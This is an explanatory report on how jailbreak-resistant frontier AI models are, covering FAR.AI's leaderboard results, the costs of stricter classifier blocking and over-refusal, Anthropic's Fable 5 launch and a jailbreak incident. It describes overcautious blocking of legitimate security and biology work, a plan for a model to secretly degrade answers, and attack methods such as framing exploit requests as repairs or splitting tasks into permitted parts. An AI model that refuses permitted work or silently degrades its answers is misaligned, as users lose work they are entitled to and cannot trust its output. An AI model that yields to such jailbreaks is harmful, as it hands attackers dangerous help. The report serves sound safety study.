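The hours experts need to break a model are hard to compare across many models, because the experts learn from each one. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

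The attacks were tried on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests asked for specific technical help with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical but more openly harmful.

Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, which took 60,000 prompts per model. Attacks that worked on at least half of the eight went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 went on to the full set of 72. An attack that reached FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold on the full set in any one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

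An attack counted as successful on a request only if the answer passed all three automated graders. One checked whether the answer gave usable help, another whether it addressed the question, and the third whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
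|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

About 6% of random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 1.8% and 46%. The expert achieved these rates without tailoring the attacks to any model or domain. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

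The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had already revealed. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the order by success rate was almost the same for both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a random search, which takes few resources, to find where its defences are weakest, but should expect a skilled attacker to succeed much more often there.

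The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the work of building them. Timm and colleagues regard the figures as a fair comparison of models for other attackers, but not as the amount those attackers would pay. Costs also differ by domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a figure of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. It also describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, which is an exaggeration, because the technical report counts jailbreaks that were universal in only one domain.

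Newer models were not always safer. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI may have strengthened its defences against biological misuse and changed the others little.

Timm and colleagues think the two strongest models owe their results to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, since both companies run classifiers around their models and the leaderboard tested each product as a whole. But the companies also train their models differently, and the researchers did not switch layers off one at a time. The leaderboard therefore shows that some complete systems withstand common attacks far better than others, but not how much each layer contributes.

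The counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked the graders' decisions against 600 answers they labelled by hand. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. The graders probably missed a smaller share of the strongest jailbreaks' successes, because otherwise so many attacks would have been unlikely to qualify. Even so, the counts must leave out some attacks that really passed the threshold.

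### Reading a search that finds nothing

The zeros in the table are harder to interpret than the other numbers. Suppose that each attack from some source has a probability p of being a universal jailbreak. Setting the chance that n independent attacks all fail, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound after a search without a success:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,500 attacks, the bound is about 0.2%. If the true rate were higher, a search of this size would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak.

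The 0.2% bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as FAR.AI's 1,500, with two random attacks for every expert-designed one. The bound is 0.3% for random attacks alone and 0.6% for expert-designed attacks, the latter only if the 500 tested are a fair sample of what such an expert would try.

0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the random search is compatible with there being no universal jailbreaks among the combinations or hundreds of thousands. Even if there were 300,000, an attacker drawing at random would need more than 300 tries on average to find one. FAR.AI's figure of over $14,200 is the same kind of lower limit, because a longer search without a success would raise it even if the model's defences had not changed.

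The calculation also assumes that the test detects every universal jailbreak tried. An attack that works on exactly three quarters of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the first round through bad luck. If the graders miss successes at their average rate, that chance rises to about 22%, so the true bounds are somewhat higher than the formula gives. However, FAR.AI ran the first round on Fable 5 and Sol at a lower reasoning setting than on the other models, which usually makes a model easier to jailbreak, and still found no universal jailbreaks.

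A much larger gap is that FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which are fixed in advance. It left out adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the model's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers had beaten 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%.

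An attacker's persistence may also matter. FAR.AI's attacks consisted of one message, sometimes with a prepared follow-up, so they could not test what happens when an attacker keeps trying. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, an independent comparison of models. According to iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This finding is hard to compare with FAR.AI's without figures for individual models, but it is a reason not to rely on short tests alone.

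Most of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measure other problems, such as prompt injection or models cheating on their tasks, so their rankings are a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best in the tracker, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weakest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Google's defences may have improved between versions, but the two tests also involve different attackers and different layers of defence.

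### What experts found in GPT-5.6

One of the two models that FAR.AI did not break belongs to a family in which the AI Security Institute had already found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is Sol. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model searched for software flaws and developed ways to exploit them.

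OpenAI had given the institute's testers much more help than a real attacker would get. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer, and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The hours they spent therefore can't be taken as an estimate of how long an outsider would need.

The two findings are consistent. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the institute reported, and FAR.AI tested Sol the week after launch, when those fixes should have been in place. The institute still expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Its experts could also adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI's stayed the same. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would probably have too much confidence in Sol, though the institute's results alone might lead them to underestimate how well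 it resists common attacks.

The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak.

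FAR.AI's $14,200 is therefore the minimum cost of one method of searching, and a skilled person may know a cheaper one. An expert who charged $200 an hour would cost $1,600 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the 27 hours it took on average to find a serious jailbreak in Anthropic's red-teaming of its first-generation classifiers would cost $5,400. None of these tests measures how long an equally skilled attacker would need to break Sol without OpenAI's help while trying to avoid a ban, which is what a defender would most like to know.

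OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 AI processor. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With blocking turned on, the success rate fell to 10.0%, and after further fixes, to zero. This last result covers only one known attack that OpenAI had specifically worked to stop, so it is even narrower than the zero results on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

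The 83.0% also bears on how much ability a model loses when it is jailbroken, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues had found large losses when attackers made Claude Opus 4 disguise its work, but OpenAI's best jailbreak caused almost none. The institute likewise reports that its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they obtained were accurate, but they cite recent research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. Developers of the strongest models should probably not count on jailbroken answers being poor.

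### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves elsewhere because its first target has become harder to attack, and the leaderboard suggests that switching between language models could be cheap. If Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sol could all give the help an attacker wants, a well-informed attacker with FAR.AI's tools would choose Grok, which costs $58 to break. This attacker's costs would not change if OpenAI made Sol a hundred times harder to break.

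Sol's safeguards make a difference if Sol can do something dangerous that the weaker models can't. Security researchers use "uplift" to mean what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow. Strong safeguards are therefore most valuable on the most capable models, and they protect less as other models gain the same capabilities.

An attacker who fails against one model will not necessarily succeed by moving to another. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker who tries several models may give up or attract the attention of security staff before finding one they can break. Each failed attempt also takes time and may lose them an account. A jailbreak that works on one model may also fail on the next. In FAR.AI's tests, some techniques helped consistently across Grok and Gemini, but others helped only on one model or in one domain.

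FAR.AI removed details of successful jailbreaks from the public report and gave the companies an unredacted version before publication, but the public ranking may still shorten an attacker's search by showing which models to try first. FAR.AI argues that publishing lets buyers and governments put pressure on the companies with weak safeguards. Whether this benefit outweighs the help to attackers depends on how quickly those companies respond.

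Attackers can also look for weaker safeguards across one company's products. According to the UK AI Security Institute, some companies let customers train a model further or use it without certain safeguards, which may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. The institute also found that safeguards could be uneven within a single category of misuse, so models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

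An attacker's easiest alternative is to use an open-weight model. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. A user can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any separate monitors. If the developer later discovers a weakness, it cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded or ban anyone from using them.

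FAR.AI's own work shows how convenient it is to switch to open-weight models. Its researchers used a jailbroken copy of one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write harmful test requests and sample answers. They also chose open-weight models to rate the requests, because commercial models often refused. Their purpose was legitimate, but an attacker could make the same switch.

At the end of 2025, the institute estimated from outside data that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, safeguards on a leading closed model can keep a new capability from most attackers for only about that long. A closed model with weak safeguards could shorten the delay.

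The institute calls such a delay an adaptation buffer. It runs from when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability to when malicious users can easily get it. How useful the buffer is depends on what defenders need to do. A program's maintainers may be able to find and fix its worst flaws in a few months, especially with access to the new model. Preparing for a new biological threat would usually take much longer.

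Developers might also make open-weight models less dangerous before release. The institute mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving harmless ones intact. It is still unclear how precisely this works in practice. If it did work, a user could not simply switch it off.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every leading developer of closed models: no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from FAR.AI's 67 building blocks should reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A company could meet this standard with defences its competitors already use, such as monitors on the model's reasoning and internal signals. Because attackers can choose the weakest model, bringing Grok and Gemini up to the standard would probably do more against common attacks than strengthening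 Fable 5 or Sol further. It would not stop attackers from using open-weight models that are capable enough for their purpose.

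## What stricter blocking costs legitimate users

A developer can make almost any attack on its model harder by blocking more requests, but most of the people affected will be legitimate users, such as a programmer fixing a security flaw or a student revising for a biology exam. How much blocking is worthwhile depends on how rare attackers are, how much trouble a wrong block causes and how much damage a missed attack could do.

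### Moving the cut-off

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the system blocks everything above a cut-off the developer sets. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but their scores overlap. If the developer lowers the cut-off, the system misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the developer needs a better classifier.

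Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate users. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier detects 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

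The invented figures below compare a looser and a stricter cut-off. They show a common pattern in which each additional attacker caught leads to more wrong blocks than the one before.

| Cut-off | Attackers caught | Attackers missed | Legitimate users blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

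Moving from the loose cut-off to the middle one catches 15 more attackers, with 600 more wrong blocks for each additional attacker caught. The strict cut-off catches only four more than the middle one, with 22,500 more wrong blocks for each.

Wrong blocks also fall unevenly. The middle cut-off blocks one harmless conversation in a thousand overall, but if all 10,000 wrong blocks fell on 100,000 conversations about security and biology, it would block one in ten of those. Someone who had 20 such conversations a week would then have about an 88% chance of at least one wrong block each week, assuming the errors were independent.

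### When a wrong block is worth it

A simple rule gives the point at which blocking becomes the better choice. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, and L the loss from letting a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and allowing has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is therefore better when

p > C/(C + L)

If a wrong block costs a user $10 in lost time and a missed attack costs $1 million, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.001% chance of being harmful. In the table, about 0.004% of the conversations that only the strict cut-off blocks are malicious, so the strict cut-off is worth using, even though 99.9% of its blocks are mistakes. If a missed attack costs $100,000 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.01%, and the middle cut-off is better.

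A tenfold change in L reverses the decision, and developers rarely know L that precisely. Most malicious requests lead to little or no harm, because the attacker gives up or fails, but a very few might contribute to a catastrophe. The average loss depends heavily on these rare cases, for which there is the least evidence. L should also include only the harm that blocking prevents, so it is smaller when an attacker could get the same help from another model.

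The rule also requires a probability, which a classifier's score is not necessarily. To convert scores into probabilities, the developer has to know what fraction of requests with each score come from attackers, but it knows only about the attackers it has found.

Attackers also adapt to the cut-off by rewording their requests until they score just below it, which makes requests in that range more dangerous than they were when the developer chose the cut-off. The developer can lower it again, but attackers may need to reword their requests only once more to get past it, while legitimate users continue to face the additional blocks.

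### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). At the launch, Anthropic warned that it had tuned these classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

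A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin for cybersecurity much larger than that of any earlier model. The margin also offers some protection against adaptive attackers. If a jailbreak gets a request only slightly past the classifier, that request will probably lie within the margin and do little harm.

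For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to trusted users |
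| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, although the safety margin catches some |

Under these categories, Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it did not mean to block that kind of request. In penetration testing, for example, a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. If Fable 5 blocks a tester who has the client's permission, the tester loses help with legitimate work, but Anthropic does not count the block as a false positive because it means to block such requests. Its false-positive figures therefore understate how often honest professionals lose help.

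Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called it a false-positive rate. The rate could also be much higher in some professions. If a tenth of all sessions concerned security or biology and every block occurred in those sessions, the safeguards could interrupt almost half of them.

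Complaints began within a day. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who said the model rejected anything tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code led to a downgrade.

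Ordinary biology questions also triggered the safeguards. According to IlSoftware.it, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered them with standard cancer terminology. A journalist at Understanding AI got a downgrade after asking "What is protein?", although the question worked normally within days.

In July, after Anthropic added a stricter classifier in response to the model's suspension, programmers reported trouble with routine work. it-daily's *False Positives* describes a case where Fable 5 would not look for unused lines of code without switching to the older model. Developers using C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "hook" and "unsafe", a standard keyword in Rust, could trigger a block.

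Suiche suspected the filter was reacting to keywords. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, but a trained classifier can still rely too heavily on particular words. The filter may also check more than the user's message. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks on a later model, Claude Opus 5, cover memory, files, search results and connected tools. If Fable 5's checks worked similarly, that might explain why some users had trouble with trivial messages. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello'*, reported complaints about harmless questions.

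Individual complaints show what kinds of request were wrongly blocked, but not how often. Independent tests provide a rough measure for some subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in advanced biology, chemistry and physics, but only 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. This implies that the safeguards blocked roughly two in five questions, none of which came from an attacker. The questions resemble what a working scientist might ask, though they are far from ordinary traffic.

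The strictness provided some security. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's internal test of simple offensive tasks, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could go back and try something else when blocked. The test does not show how much of the improvement came from the larger safety margin rather than better classifiers.

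Anthropic defends the launch mainly by arguing that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for the weeks or months it would have taken to improve its safeguards. This is a strong argument for people whose work has nothing to do with the restricted subjects. Fortune (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, found Fable 5 better than nearly every other public model he had used. Even Suiche thought it sensible to start with strict rules and relax them later. The argument is weaker for biologists and security researchers, who had to wait anyway.

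### Restrictions that users could not see

When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, the system notified the user. For work on advanced AI development, Anthropic initially planned to make the model's answers worse without notifying users. It disclosed this plan on page 13 of the model's safety report. IlSoftware.it lists the affected work as building systems that train models across many computers, designing specialised machine-learning chips, and preparing the first stage of training for new language models.

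A hidden reduction in quality can do more damage than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Someone who receives deliberately poor code may spend days trying to fix it or draw false conclusions from an experiment. Researchers comparing models could not tell whether a bad result reflected the model's ability or the safeguard. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and argued that a model that secretly became less intelligent was misaligned. A critic quoted by Fortune objected more broadly that concentrating these capabilities in a few hands slows scientific progress.

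Anthropic reversed the plan the day after the launch. It would now visibly route requests for help with training frontier models to Opus 4.8. According to IlSoftware.it, the company acknowledged underestimating the need for transparency.

But visible safeguards are easier to probe. An attacker who receives a notice can reword the request until the notice no longer appears, whereas an attacker facing a hidden safeguard has to infer from the answers whether it is active. Secrecy only delays a competent attacker, who can ask questions with known answers and check the quality of the replies. It also leaves every legitimate user wondering whether a poor answer was deliberate. A developer can avoid this and keep some of the security benefit by hiding only which layer intervened, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend.

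### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

A fallback lowers C, the cost of a wrong block, because the user still gets an answer. This gives the developer a reason to choose a stricter cut-off, which wrongly blocks more requests. In the earlier case, a missed attack costs $100,000 and the middle cut-off was better. If a fallback reduces the cost of a wrong block from $10 to $2 and still prevents the whole loss, the threshold falls from 0.01% to 0.002%, and the strict cut-off becomes the better choice.

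The fallback model may also help attackers, so the block prevents only the additional harm that the stronger model could have enabled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, concludes that the model gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers consistently divert them. Without a jailbreak, neither attackers nor defenders can therefore get more help on these tasks than Opus 4.8 provides.

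What users lose depends on the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap is a rough estimate of how much performance users lose. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

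A change of model partway through can disrupt an open-ended project more than a single question. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes a later version, most Claude applications automatically send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but developers who use the API must set up this fallback themselves.

### Making the classifiers more accurate

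A better classifier can reduce wrong blocks without letting more attackers through, but building one takes time. When Fable 5 launched, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the blocking in the following weeks by rewriting the classifier's constitution, with advice from internal and external experts, and retraining the classifier. In tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could get help with everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, and health workers could get more help with clinical tasks.

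The new classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Training the classifier better may not solve this, because harmful and beneficial projects can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, researchers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A more accurate classifier can separate a student's homework from research on dangerous viruses, but not necessarily well-intentioned virologists from malicious ones.

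Cybersecurity blocks also became less common with Fable 5.1. Kelly, writing for the security vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that users of its programming tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Some of this drop comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, whereas Fable 5 often blocked this. Such a change can reduce blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

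Even with Fable 5.1, users of the most capable model had more defensive programming wrongly blocked than users of the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was more capable of cyberattacks.

Outsiders can only partly check these improvements. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unofficial test, counted how often Fable 5 blocked harmless multiple-choice exam questions. It warns that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model, so a published rate may soon be out of date.

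Improving a classifier also requires examples of its mistakes, and collecting them reduces privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable future models, partly to detect complex attacks and partly to find and reduce false positives. It promises to log every time a person looks at this data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new Claude models on it. These promises don't help customers whose work is too confidential for another company to store.

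Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that safety monitoring is now close to potential government visibility. Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention. This protects the confidential work of customers who qualify, but smaller customers may have to choose between privacy and the best model.

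### Verified access for professionals

Verification lets the developer know who is making a request, which can't be established from the text alone. A company can then use a higher cut-off for verified professionals than for everybody else. Mythos 5 is an extreme example, since approved organisations get the same model as Fable 5 users but with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that on 30 April OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, two weeks after Anthropic opened its own verification programme. Bellan reports in *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries* that OpenAI later gave a newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a large group of partners for testing.

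Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, requires applicants to prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they meet certain security requirements. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days and assigns successful applicants to one of three tiers: Defense, Red Team or Specialized Access. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, so a firm that wants to use the model on a customer's systems has to apply separately.

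Some people get approval quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa describes being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. But independent researchers and bug hunters, however experienced, can apply only for Defense Access, and only on a paid plan. Anthropic may also turn down organisations that it can't identify with confidence, whose main business is not defence, or that work in countries where they might be forced to share their access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every new organisation together with the US government.

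Each of these criteria has a security reason, but together they exclude people for circumstances those people may be unable to change. A defender in a country with an intrusive government may need strong tools more than most, yet be less likely to get them. Early access also favoured large institutions. Bellan cites a *Financial Times* report that the recipients of Mythos included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A small charity with one part-time technician would probably find it harder to apply.

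Verification also reduces privacy, because Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares this to the checks that banks make on their customers, and questions whether Anthropic's aim is safety or protection from lawsuits. Like Anthropic, banks have to judge whether unusual activity is criminal. But offensive security work is unusual by nature, so a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour will often flag members for doing the work they joined the programme to do.

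Verified accounts are also worth stealing, so Anthropic will require Defense Access users to adopt phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. These rules make a stolen account or key less useful, but they create more work for small teams and don't stop a verified user who turns malicious.

A company can avoid some of these problems by offering a restricted tool instead of open access to the model. In August 2026, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security. The product scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. This gives an attacker fewer options than a model that accepts any request, but it also limits researchers with unusual problems, and only customers on Anthropic's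 enterprise plans can use it.

### Stricter rules only where harm is severe

The decision rule also implies that a developer should use different cut-offs for different subjects, because L varies so much between them. Failing to block a request for help with cheating in a video game does far less harm than failing to block a request for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover cheating in games.

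Fable 5.1 lets users look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run and people can't easily read. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Which form a user has is therefore a reasonable clue to intent, but the rule also blocks defenders who need to check a supplier's software and don't have its source code.

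Anthropic also tries to allow help that attackers could get elsewhere. It blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but wants it to find and fix the ones they can. Under this policy, the restrictions should loosen as competitors catch up. The company therefore has to track what other models can do. If it underestimates them, it blocks defenders for no benefit, and if it overestimates them, it gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere.

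Narrow restrictions leave more room for an attacker to split a task into permitted parts. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers divided the work into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as repairs and explanations. They got an exploit in four of these sessions, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

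Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 contributed little, and blocking its part would have prevented little harm. To block it, Anthropic would have to block explanations of common flaws and tests that check whether a repair works, which programmers need all the time. In this case, the harm prevented is probably too small to justify denying programmers that help.

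This approach hinders particular professions. Biologists face the strictest rules because biological misuse could do the most damage, yet Anthropic considers biology and medicine the fields where AI could help the world most. The rule that spares most users from unnecessary blocks therefore delays some of the most valuable research. Anthropic has opened a verification programme for the life sciences to reduce the delay, but it has the same problems of exclusion as the one for cybersecurity.

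### Scoring over-refusal beside misuse

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so some benchmarks also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of 500 harmful prompts written by experts with a harmless one on a similar topic. For instance, it might pair a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for a history of that crime.

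Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the tested model's response contains usable help. Three language models answer each question by majority vote, and the risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a "yes". Another model determines how many harmless prompts the tested model refused. A lower score is better on both measures.

| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
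|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

The models at the two ends of the table show the expected trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least help with harmful requests but refused about one in five harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused almost no harmless prompts but gave a great deal of harmful help. But the trade-off is not fixed. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both scores, so Haiku's extra refusals did not make it safer than o3. A developer with a model like Haiku can improve the model's training before having to choose between security and usefulness.

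All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Scale AI's leaderboard also lists newer models, the best with a risk score of 8.24, but gives no over-refusal scores for them. We therefore can't tell from it whether newer models have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuse more of both. The harmless prompts deal with sensitive subjects, so a model that refuses 21% of them doesn't necessarily refuse 21% of everyday requests.

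Anthropic publishes more recent figures for its own models in the Fable 5.1 system card. Its tests use clearly harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive topics, in seven languages. Anthropic ran the requests through its API without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model), and again with the Claude.ai system prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Same, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, Claude.ai |
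|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For every model, the instructions made harmful answers rarer and wrong refusals more common. Fable 5.1's rate of unsafe answers fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while its rate of refusing harmless requests rose by only 0.34 percentage points. But harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones in real traffic, so the additional wrong refusals could still outnumber the harmful answers prevented.

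Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it uses with the model in its products. The results therefore show Fable 5 refusing only 0.01% of harmless requests through the API, even though its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions at launch. A customer who relied on this figure would have expected one of the most permissive models available.

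## What developers and governments do when a safeguard fails

No cut-off that leaves a model useful will stop every jailbreak, so a developer also has to find the jailbreaks that work, judge how dangerous they are and repair the safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic had to do this in public while disagreeing with the US government about whether a particular jailbreak was dangerous.

### From launch to withdrawal in three days

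Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. The method presented the search for flaws as routine repair. According to Anthropic, it got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides then spent hours on the phone. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic did not mention such a request in its public statement that week.

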